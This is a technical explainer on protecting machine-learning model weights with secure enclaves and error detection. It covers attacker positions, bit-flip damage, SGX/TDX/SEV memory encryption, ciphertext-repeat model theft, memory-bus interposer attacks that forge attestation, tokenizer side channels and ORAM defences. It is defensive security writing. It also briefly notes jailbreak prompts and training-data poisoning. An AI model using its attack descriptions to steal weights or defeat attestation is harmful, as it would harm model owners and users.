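# Protecting machine learning models with secure enclaves and error detection

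## How a running model can be stolen or altered

A trained neural network is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies inputs by them. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. An attacker who copies them can run the model without restrictions, remove its safety training and adapt it for other purposes. An attacker can also change what the model does by altering the weights or interfering with the arithmetic, possibly without anyone noticing.

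Two families of techniques, both older than large neural networks, address these dangers. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is used here mainly to prevent theft. It is a hardware-isolated region of a machine whose memory the machine's operating system and operator cannot read. Error detection can reveal alterations by adding a little redundant information to stored data or to a calculation, so that a later check can find a wrong value.

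Enclaves began on ordinary processors. Arm's TrustZone split a chip into a normal side and a protected side, which phone makers used for secrets such as payment keys. Intel's SGX let a single program keep memory that the operating system could not read. AMD's SEV protected a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, and AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX refined this approach. An enclave that covers a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 dates TrustZone to 2004, SGX to 2015, SEV to 2017, and SEV-SNP and TDX to the early 2020s.

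Error detection is much older than secure enclaves. A parity bit, chosen to make the number of ones in a word even, reveals a single flipped bit but not which one. Richard Hamming's codes, published in 1950, also locate the bad bit, so the machine can repair it. Checksums detect errors in files and network packets but don't repair them. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed in 1984, carries row or column sums through a matrix calculation and checks them against the result. The designers of these methods meant them to catch errors from noise and failing parts, not deliberate sabotage.

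### The path of the weights

Companies often run their models on rented machines. The model's weights therefore pass through equipment that someone else owns, and the risk differs at each stage.

The model's weights can first be attacked in storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a reference design in which the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key management service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage, since it is useless without the key. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can still edit the key service's access policy and give themselves permission to decrypt the file. A thief can also copy the encrypted file and wait until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Someone with write access can damage or replace the file without reading it.

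The next point of exposure is the memory of the host, meaning the server together with its operating system, its hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several virtual machines) and whoever operates them. The weights normally have to be unencrypted there because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need. On an unprotected server, the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read that memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by encrypting its memory with keys the host never has.

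Attackers with physical access are harder to stop. SecurityWeek reports that researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits on the memory bus of current servers and captures data from Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks out of scope. However, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists stopping devices on the memory bus from leaking data or code among the goals of NVIDIA's product. NVIDIA's GPUs depend on the processor vendors for this protection.

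The weights travel from host memory to the accelerator over a link, usually PCIe. The accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, in most cases a GPU. Engineers routinely attach analysers to PCIe connectors to debug new chips, and the same equipment can record a model in transit. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. The link carries traffic in both directions, so someone in the middle can alter the data as well as record it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats PCIe as an untrusted link, open to both recording and alteration.

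The weights end up in accelerator memory and stay there. The serving software loads them once at startup, and every pass through the model reads them without modifying them. One deployment may answer millions of requests from the same copy, which gives an attacker plenty of time. The memory layout also helps the attacker. In two models that Jain and colleagues measured, more than 90% of the address ranges sat on contiguous physical memory, so a raw dump preserves most of the model's structure. They reassembled pieces of a Llama model, of up to 11 GB, from such a dump in about eight hours. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture and had one correct input and output to test against.

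Sources agree that NVIDIA's H100, of the Hopper generation, does not encrypt this memory. The chip controls who may read it, but the weights are stored there as plain values. Sources disagree about the newer Blackwell generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts this memory, while Jain and colleagues describe both Hopper and Blackwell as relying on access control, because decrypting on every read would slow the chips too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* could not test a B100 because no cloud provider yet offered one in the relevant mode. It seems safer to assume that the weights are unencrypted on both generations.

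A large model also needs several accelerators and links between them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, is unencrypted on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell. Beyond the rack, the weights may cross ordinary data-centre networks that the GPU's protections do not cover, and one machine without an enclave is enough to expose them.

NVIDIA's confidential mode, which extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU, is meant to protect data from host memory onwards. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on a Blackwell system it protects the weights on the CPU, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and between GPUs. But operators must switch it on, and Jain and colleagues say most inference (the running of a finished model) is now done without it because of the delay it adds.

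### Three attackers

Along this path an attacker can occupy three positions.

A co-tenant is another customer of the same cloud, who may share the GPU itself or rent a neighbouring machine or a GPU on the same internal network. Co-tenants start with no special privileges and have to find a gap in the isolation between customers. Jain and colleagues describe one such gap, in which a host that took no part in serving the model ran a modified driver and used idle moments on the PCIe link to copy out the contents of GPU memory. Idle moments were plentiful, since traffic on the link peaked at 6 GB per second in their measurements, during loading, against a capacity of 32 GB per second.

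An attacker may have administrator access to the host, either as a dishonest employee or as an outsider who has broken in. According to Gu and colleagues, such an attacker may control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, install different firmware on the GPU, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave.

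Someone with physical access can put a recording device on a bus or remove the GPU. They could also try cutting open the chip package to probe the memory inside, but Gu and colleagues place this attack outside the threat model for confidential mode because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Those obstacles are less likely to deter a state than a criminal.

Defences differ in which of these three attackers they address. CloakLM scrambles the layout of weights in GPU memory so that stolen bytes are hard to reassemble, and it needs no special hardware. But it assumes the host's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, so it offers some protection against neighbours and bus recorders but none against a dishonest administrator, whom enclaves are designed to exclude. Enclaves can't keep the service running, however, because whoever controls the host can turn it off.

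### Reading and changing, accident and attack

Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot read the weights, and integrity means that nobody can change the weights or the computation without detection. Encryption provides confidentiality but does not automatically provide integrity. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that an attacker who alters encrypted traffic probably cannot choose the result, but can still introduce errors that go unnoticed. Confidential mode therefore attaches an authentication code to each message, a short tag computed with a secret key. If the message changes, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. An attacker could also record a message with a valid tag and send it again later, so both ends keep a running count of messages to prevent this.

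An attacker who can corrupt a GPU's memory may also be able to read confidential data from it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted a GPU's page table, the table that records the physical memory each program may use. They used Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. An unprivileged program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, which let the researchers leak a language model's weights. They also altered a single branch instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. This left the weights intact, so a check on the weights alone would not have detected the change.

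The attack in *GPUHammer* (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a workstation GPU with error correction switched off. Data-centre GPUs use a different type of memory, and the tests flipped no bits on one of these, an A100.

Most bit errors are accidental. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes hardware faults and silent data corruption (wrong values that no check reports) as unavoidable at the scale of today's accelerator clusters. Simple error-correcting codes handle such faults well because they are rare and mostly independent. SECDED, the code used in many memories, corrects one flipped bit in each protected word and detects two. If one word in a million suffers a flip between checks, and flips are independent, fewer than one word in 10^18 suffers three, the number at which the code can fail silently.

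An attacker can get around error correction by aiming for several bit flips in the same memory word. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this from an unprivileged program and took control of a GPU whose error correction was on. Checksums are also vulnerable. They use no secret, so an intruder who can rewrite both the weights and the stored checksum can compute a new one to match. An authentication code resists this as long as the intruder cannot get the key.

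### What one flipped bit can do

Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For ordinary values, with sign bit *s*, exponent field *E* and fraction field *F*, the number is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128).

The value 0.5 is 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction field holds zero. Flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.504, which will hardly affect the model's output. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent field to 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. If the model multiplies that weight by an input of 2, the result exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and the error spreads to everything computed from it.

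Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, not just 0.5, has a zero in the top exponent bit. Trained weights are mostly well below 2, so flipping that bit multiplies nearly all of them by 2^128.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured the effect of single bit flips on the accuracy of 19 image classifiers. In most of the models, at least one flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%, and they estimate that 40–50% of a model's parameters contain a bit whose flip reduces it by more than 10%. In an earlier experiment, random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced accuracy by no more than 5%, but Hong and colleagues object that this result covered one specific scenario and only accidental errors. The bfloat16 layout supports their caution, since one random flip in sixteen lands on the top exponent bit. Their classifiers were small by present standards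 and used a 32-bit format, so the percentages may not apply to language models, though flipping an exponent bit changes a parameter's value in the same way.

Storing the weights of a digit classifier at low precision cut the share of parameters vulnerable to a bit flip from about 50% to 1–2%, because a low-precision weight has no exponent to inflate. This reduces the damage from a flip but doesn't detect it.

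### Threats and defences

The table pairs each threat with the mechanism meant to stop it. Several of the pairings are only partial.

| Threat | Who or what causes it | Mechanism meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the stored weights | Intruder in the cloud account, storage operator | Encryption, with the key released only to an enclave that has proved what software it runs (attestation) |
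| Reading weights in host memory | Host's administrator | Confidential virtual machine |
| Recording or altering traffic to the GPU | Host's administrator, physical intruder | Confidential mode: encryption plus authentication codes |
| Reading GPU memory through software | Host's administrator, co-tenant | Confidential mode: access control |
| Recording the host's memory bus | Physical intruder | Memory encryption, which researchers have defeated and Intel does not promise to hold here |
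| Probing memory inside the GPU package | Well-equipped physical intruder | None beyond the difficulty of the attack |
| Putting an old copy of data back | Host's administrator | Freshness checks, such as message counters |
| Chance bit flips in memory | Radiation, worn or faulty parts | Error-correcting code |
| Deliberate bit flips | Co-tenant | Error-correcting code in part; authentication codes on the weights |
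| Altered weight file | Anyone with write access | Authentication code; a checksum catches accidents only |
| Wrong arithmetic | Faulty accelerator | ABFT, repeated computation |
| Substituted model or software | Host's administrator | Attestation, replay of the computation elsewhere |
| Crafted inputs, copying through outputs, poisoned training data | Users, competitors, suppliers of data | Neither family |

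Neither secure enclaves nor error detection stops the attacks in the last row. A user can write a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. A competitor can send a model many questions and train a copy on the answers. Someone who plants examples in the training data can give the finished model a behaviour its owner never wanted. In all three cases the hardware works properly and the computation is correct. The enclave runs the approved software, and the poisoned weights pass their checksum because the owner computed it from those same weights.

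Stricter enclaves would not stop a competitor from copying a model through its answers. elsiejang1 relays a requirement from the research organisation RAND that code inside an enclave should output only the model's responses, and never the weights, the key or intermediate values. The responses are all such a competitor needs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for defences against extracting the weights and architecture from a deployed model. Such defences would have to examine or restrict the questions and answers to work against this kind of copying, for example by limiting how many queries one customer may send.

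## Enclave memory: isolation, encryption and what still leaks

To keep the host from reading model weights in memory, the processor blocks software outside the enclave from accessing the enclave's memory and encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, including in its caches, so only the access check protects it there. Data on the memory bus is protected only by encryption, because the access check doesn't apply there. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first released by Intel in 2021) explains that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so only the access check separates one SGX enclave from another.

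### One write and one read

Processors move data to and from memory in 64-byte cache lines, each of which can hold 32 bfloat16 weights. Suppose the serving software in a TDX confidential virtual machine writes one of these lines while loading a model.

1. The processor translates the program's address into a physical address and checks that this part of memory belongs to the virtual machine.
2. The line sits unencrypted in the processor's cache until the cache needs the space.
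3. On its way out, the line passes through an encryption engine between the caches and the memory controller. As *EC-CFI* (2023) describes, the upper bits of the physical address hold a key identifier, which the engine looks up in an internal table. Each virtual machine has its own key.
4. The engine encrypts the line with AES-XTS, a standard cipher mode in which the result depends on the address as well as the data.
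5. If integrity mode is on, the engine also computes an authentication code with the SHA-3 hash function. According to *TME-Box* (2024), each code covers one cache line.
6. The memory module stores the encrypted line and the code, along with an ownership bit that marks the line as part of a confidential virtual machine.

A read also begins with an access check, which vendors implement differently. Early SGX processors sent any request from outside the enclave to a dummy page, where, as *SGX-Bomb* describes, reads returned only ones and writes had no effect. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023).

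If the request passes, the engine fetches the line, decrypts it, recomputes the authentication code and compares it with the stored one. Without integrity mode, a line altered on the bus decrypts to different values, and the program uses them.

An intruder on the memory bus could save a line of memory with its authentication code and ownership bit, then put the old copy back later. The code alone can't detect this, so the hardware also needs a freshness check. Early SGX had one, but Cheng and colleagues write that TDX has no defence against physical attacks that roll memory back.

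### How a counter tree detects old data

Early SGX kept a counter for each protected line of memory and increased it with every write. The line's authentication code depended on the counter's current value, so an old copy of the line, whose code was computed with an earlier value, failed the check.

The counters take up too much room to keep on the chip, however, and an intruder could roll back a counter in memory together with its line. The processor therefore protects the counters the same way it protects the data. It groups them into blocks of eight and gives each block its own code and its own counter one level up. It then groups those counters by eight, and so on. The top counters stay on the chip, where the intruder can't reach them. To read a line, the processor moves up the tree, checking each block against the counter above it until it reaches a counter stored on the chip. If an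 intruder has rolled back a block at any level, its check against the counter above fails.

With *r* counters on the chip and *L* levels of counters in memory, such a tree covers *r* × 8^*L* cache lines. Johnson and colleagues describe two ways to protect more memory. Adding counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion to *r*, while adding a level multiplies it by eight.

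*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that SGX's protected memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. To keep the tree of counters, Intel would have needed either 2,048 times as many counters on the chip or four more levels, since three would have multiplied the capacity by only 512. Each level can add another memory access to a read, and the tree itself takes up memory. If a block of eight counters fills one cache line, the lowest level needs an eighth as much memory as the data, the next a sixty-fourth, and the whole tree about a seventh. A model with 70 billion parameters in bfloat16 takes 140 GB, so its counters would take about another 20 GB.

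Johnson and colleagues call this use of memory "onerous". They cite many studies in which programs that relied heavily on SGX memory ran slower because fetching the integrity tree used up bandwidth. Intel dropped the tree from its large servers. Without it, they write, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory operation.

### What larger memory cost in protection

Intel replaced part of what the tree did with a single bit for each line of memory, kept in the spare storage that server memory has for error correction. The bit records whether the last write to the line came from an enclave. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, the processor returns a fixed value, so the software can't read even the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The processor checks the bit after error correction,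 so a chance bit flip that the memory can repair doesn't shut SGX down.

The bit doesn't help when two addresses inside the protected region map to the same memory location, which would let one enclave overwrite another's data. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware that could detect such aliases while the machine runs, so trusted firmware checks for them once, at startup.

These measures stop attacks by software but not by someone with a device on the memory bus, according to Intel's comparison of the two SGX generations. In the table below, the SGX entries for integrity and freshness come from that comparison, and most of the TDX and SEV-SNP entries come from Cheng and colleagues. Encryption is deterministic when writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists SEV, TDX and current SGX as deterministic.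 *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the capacity of confidential virtual machines.

| | Early SGX | Current SGX | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to 512 MB | Up to 1 TB | Several TB | Several TB |
| Encryption | AES-128, not deterministic | AES-XTS, deterministic | AES-XTS, deterministic | AES, deterministic |
| Keys | One for all enclaves | One for all enclaves | One per virtual machine | One per virtual machine |
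| Integrity | Authentication codes, against software and physical attacks | Ownership bit, against software only | Ownership bit; optional authentication code on each line | Ownership table, against software only |
| Freshness | Counter tree, against software and physical attacks | Against software only | Against software only | Against software only |

The 140 GB model is more than 250 times too large for early SGX, so it has to run on one of the later designs, which have weaker guarantees.

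Losing freshness probably matters less for the weights than losing integrity. The weights don't change after loading, so an intruder can't restore an older version of them, only whatever that memory held before the model loaded. The program's keys and intermediate results do change, and deterministic encryption exposes some of those changes.

### Why deterministic encryption leaks

Yuan and colleagues give the general form of this encryption. To store a value *v* at address *a*, the processor first computes a mask *m* = *T*(*a*) from the address, and the ciphertext is then

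*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*,

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and *P* is the cipher under a secret key. The mask makes equal values look different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so writing the same value again at the same address gives the same ciphertext. Adding a counter to the mask would prevent this, but then the processor would have to store the counters.

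Someone who can watch the ciphertext can learn from it without decrypting it. If the ciphertext at one address stays the same after a write, the program wrote the value that was already there. Earlier researchers used such repeats to recover cryptographic keys.

Neural networks can also be exposed, even though their weights stay fixed, because the program often writes intermediate results to the same addresses. Two arbitrary floating-point numbers are rarely equal, but Yuan and colleagues found that the nonlinear functions between a network's layers make repeats common. ReLU, for example, turns every negative input into zero, and which inputs are negative depends on the weights. If the program writes two zeros in a row to one address, the ciphertext repeats, and an observer may infer that both inputs were negative.

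### Recovering a model from repeated ciphertext

The HyperTheft attack turns a record of these repeats into a working model. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate network on records from their own models until it could take a record from an unfamiliar model and output weights for a substitute that does the same task. These weights are not a copy of the victim's, since many sets of weights can do the same task and the attack needs to produce only one.

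The attacker must be able to see the ciphertext of memory writes, either as the host's administrator or through a device on the memory bus. Beyond that, they need to know only what kind of input the model takes and whether it classifies inputs or predicts a number. They don't have to query the model or know its structure.

The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights from victims that included ResNet image classifiers, a small network that predicts stock prices, and vision transformers. On tasks with two classes, the substitutes were 77–97% accurate, against 90–98% for the victims. Guessing would score 50% on these tasks, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. With ten classes, a single shallow substitute for a ResNet scored only 68–73%, but a vote among 21 substitutes raised this to 91–94%. The votes all came from the same recorded runs, so voting required no further access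 to the victim, but the attacker must record at least one run for each class.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about large models. For the networks that ran entirely inside the enclave, the researchers simulated the recording because the tool they needed didn't work with AMD's current firmware. They report that the attack still worked when 63 of every 64 memory writes were missing from the record, which makes the simulation less of a concern. The second limit seems more serious: for the vision transformers, only the attention layers were inside the enclave, and the attacker could see the rest of the model. The researchers did not recover a large transformer that an enclave protected in full, and none of the models they attacked was a language model. A model on a GPU also keeps its intermediate results mostly in GPU memory, where someone recording the host's memory wouldn't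 see them.

Even an imperfect substitute can be useful to an attacker. An attacker who trained a copy from scratch on the victim's answers needed at least 80% as many queries as the victim had training examples to match its accuracy, but only about 15% when starting from HyperTheft's weights. An attacker could also use the substitutes to find which weights to corrupt to do the most damage. When the attacker knew the victim's structure, 93–99% of the weights that were critical in the substitute were also critical in the victim.

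The same leak exposes users' data. *CipherSteal* (2025) recovers a network's inputs from repeated ciphertext without knowing its structure or weights.

Chip makers have tried to stop software from seeing the ciphertext. TDX returns zeros when outside software reads encrypted memory, and AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. Neither measure hides the ciphertext that travels over the memory bus. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the program stores them, so that values rarely repeat. They expect neural networks to tolerate the noise but did not test this.

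### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Intel processors that each attack affects.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical | Physical, to the motherboard | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
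| Cost of the device | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records memory traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Records memory traffic |
| Processors | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| Main result | Theft of an SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | Theft of an attestation key valid for SGX and TDX; theft of signing keys from SEV-SNP |

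Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that exploits the memory aliases Intel's firmware looks for at startup. Intel (2025) describes a device that creates these aliases and so gains arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected data. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes in response to the same team's BadRAM attack of 2024. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace, and maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out. SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness.

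WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit deterministic encryption, which lets an attacker build a dictionary linking ciphertexts to values when there are few possible values. Weights are a poor target because AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so each ciphertext block covers eight bfloat16 weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Signing keys are easier to recover. The software that Chuang and colleagues attacked processes a key a few bits at a time, using each piece to pick an entry from a small table. They learned each piece by recognising the entry's ciphertext.

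The stolen signing key matters because a model's owner relies on attestation, the signed proof of what software an enclave runs, to decide whether to release the key to the weights. WireTap broke this mechanism for SGX, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes. TEE.fail extended the attack to TDX, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With the stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any SGX or TDX report, including reports for software that wasn't running in an enclave.

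They then forged the evidence for GPU workloads. A server's GPU has its own attestation, and the researchers presented one from a different computer as their own. They ran a notebook tool and a front end for a language model without enclave protection. Both were built on a common software kit for confidential computing, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. A model owner who relied on such evidence could release the weights to an ordinary server, where the administrator could copy them from memory without having to decrypt them on the bus. One stolen key could be used for many such frauds, at least until Intel learned of the theft and revoked it.

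Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons to build a device that records memory traffic, a setup that an earlier estimate they cite priced at about $170,000. The device could record only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX. They therefore also had to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the right module. An outsider would find it hard to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but the company that runs the server already has both.

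### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel says its encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation.

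Intel's reply is consistent with what it had already published. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the newer encryption protects only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not one who watches it as the data changes. It therefore protects against someone who removes a memory module and reads it, but not against a device left on the bus.

Many people have nonetheless expected more protection against physical attacks. Cheng and colleagues, working from Intel's public documentation, include attackers who probe buses in TDX's threat model, and the only limit they mention is that TDX can't stop these attackers from rolling memory back. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to address.

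The vendors' reply is reasonable for model owners who trust the data centre's guards and technicians but worry about remote administrators or hackers who take over the hypervisor, since all three attacks require physical access to the machine. Other owners distrust the data centre itself, perhaps because a competitor owns it or a foreign government could compel its staff. Excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection these owners wanted from an enclave, because the operator controls both the hardware and the operating system, and $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a leading model.

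An enclave still gives the second kind of owner some protection, because an administrator who wants to steal the weights must also be able to open a server or work with someone who can. A company that gives administrator rights and physical access to different people would make a TEE.fail attack harder for its staff, but not for a management that had decided to cheat.

Most of the available remedies require trusting the operator again. Some services now check that a processor is in a known cloud facility before sending it secrets, and Chuang and colleagues suggest going further and accepting only specific processors in places known to be secure. Intel similarly advises platform owners to identify which machines are theirs. Such checks would stop someone from using a forged report to pass off a machine at home as a cloud server, but they can't show that the facility's operators are honest,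 which is what this owner doubts.

Intel also recommends the integrity mode of its memory encryption, available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM. But authentication codes don't hide repeated ciphertext, so this mode does little against a device that only observes memory traffic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in current processors with an update. Any fix for deterministic encryption will therefore require new hardware, whose designers will face the same trade-off between counters and capacity.

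### What addresses reveal

Even with better encryption, memory addresses would still leak because the processor has to send them to the memory. Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that someone with physical access can read these addresses from the bus and reconstruct a program's pattern of memory accesses. The host's software can detect similar patterns without extra hardware, by controlling page faults or monitoring the processor's shared caches. It can detect which 64-byte line the program touched, but not its contents.

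Most of a neural network's arithmetic reveals little through its memory accesses, because a matrix multiplication accesses the same addresses in the same order whatever the numbers are. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, can be exceptions. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that popular machine learning frameworks widely use activation functions whose memory accesses depend on their input. Its attack uses these accesses to recover weights from SGX enclaves.

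The tokenizer, which turns a prompt into the numbered pieces of text that a language model takes as input, leaks much more. It usually runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. A common type first looks up each character in a vocabulary table, then looks up neighbouring pairs in a second table that lists which pairs it may merge and their priority. It merges the highest-priority pair and repeats until no listed pair remains.

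Both tables stay at fixed addresses while the server runs, so an attacker can work out in advance which address belongs to which entry. In an example from Lee, Wang and colleagues, the tokenizer processes the word "BPE" with a marker for the space before it. The first lookups reveal the marker and the letters B, P and E, and the next reveal the three neighbouring pairs. In the following round, the tokenizer looks up a pair that begins with the marker and B already joined, so the attacker knows that those two were merged. The attacker can reconstruct the prompt by repeating this reasoning.

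An earlier attack, TDXRay, reconstructed users' prompts from an unmodified virtual machine on Intel TDX while all of the virtual machine's memory remained encrypted. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several families of models. The attack reveals prompts but not the model's weights, so it threatens the service's customers more than the model's owner.

### The cost of hiding the pattern

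The standard defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which rearranges data and adds dummy accesses so that the memory addresses reveal nothing about which entry the program looked up. It is slow for tokenizers, which make many small lookups. A common design arranges the entries in a tree and reads a whole path from root to leaf for every lookup. In tests by Lee, Wang and colleagues, this design made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Tokenization normally takes only 3–10% of the time before a model's first word of output, but with this defence that whole wait became 3.1 times as long on average and 5.1 times as long in the worst case. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't see its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower.

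OTRO starts from an older design called square-root ORAM, which stores the table in a secret shuffled order so that each lookup goes to a location that looks random. Reading the same location twice would reveal a repeated lookup, so the program keeps recently used entries in a small store and scans all of it on every lookup. If the entry is already there, the program reads a dummy location instead. These lookups alone make the tokenizer 3.6 times slower, but the program must also reshuffle the whole table after a set number of lookups, which makes the tokenizer 114 times slower overall.

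A tokenizer's tables never change, which lets Lee, Wang and colleagues avoid most of that wait. OTRO keeps a few dozen copies of the tables, each in a different secret order, and reshuffles used copies while others answer lookups. It also splits long prompts into chunks so the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

OTRO was tested in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. For three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, it about doubled the delay before the first word for 2,000-word prompts, but shortened it by 2–4% for 100,000-word prompts. The reduction comes from overlapping CPU and GPU work, so an unprotected tokenizer with the same overlap would presumably be faster still. In a serving test with Llama-3.1-8B, throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected system's. The slowest 1% of requests waited 3–4% longer for their first word at full load and 13–28% longer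 at lighter loads. The copies take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is little compared with the model itself.

OTRO worked less well for Gemma-3-4B. This smaller model processes prompts so quickly that the CPU can't reshuffle the tables in time. For prompts longer than 16,000 words, the first word still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as normal to appear.

OTRO also doesn't hide the length of a prompt. Lee, Wang and colleagues used 20,000 real prompts to measure how much this reveals, assuming that the attacker has all of them and wants to know which one a user sent. The attacker starts with 14.3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the length in bytes cuts this to 5.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 46 equally likely prompts. The number of table lookups would narrow the choice to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to bring it back to about 46. Long prompts are harder to protect because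 few share the same length. Above 500 bytes, length alone left the attacker with about two candidates. A real attacker would have no such list and would learn much less from the length.

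## Remote attestation and the release of model keys

A model's owner has to load the weights into an enclave before the enclave can protect them, and the enclave usually runs on a machine in someone else's building. The owner therefore needs evidence that the enclave is real and that its software will keep the weights inside. Remote attestation supplies that evidence, and a key service releases the decryption key only if the evidence passes a set of checks.

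### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a developer rents a server with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key service, and puts both encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.

The server then starts a confidential virtual machine. Each stage of the startup hashes the next stage before running it and adds the hash to a protected register:

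*M*′ = H(*M* ‖ H(*c*)),

where *M* is the register's old value, *M*′ its new value, *c* the component about to run, H a hash function and ‖ the joining of two strings. The final value is the measurement. Software can add to the register but can't choose its value, so a malicious component can't erase the record of its own loading.

A designer can also build the chain by storing the expected hash of each stage inside the stage before it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a chain in the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. AMD's processor hashes the firmware, the kernel and a small startup file system. That file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, where an attestation program checks each application.

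The virtual machine also creates a fresh key pair and has the hardware include the public key in the signed report, together with a nonce, a random number chosen by whoever will check the report. Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data, puts SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce) in the report, according to *TLS and TEEs* by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina. The nonce shows that the report is new. The public key lets the owner send back a secret that only this virtual machine can read.

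*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the processor and the GPU each sign their evidence. On TDX, a separate enclave on the same server signs the report with an attestation key. Intel certifies a processor key, which in turn certifies the attestation key. Software in the virtual machine sends another nonce to the GPU, which returns signed measurements of its firmware and settings. The GPU derives the signing key at each boot, and an identity key embedded in the chip signs that key.

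A verifier checks the evidence from both the GPU and the processor. For the GPU, it follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked, downloads the reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the reported measurements one by one. It checks the processor's report against Intel's certificates in a similar way. But Intel can't know what the developer's virtual machine should contain, so the developer has to supply that reference value.

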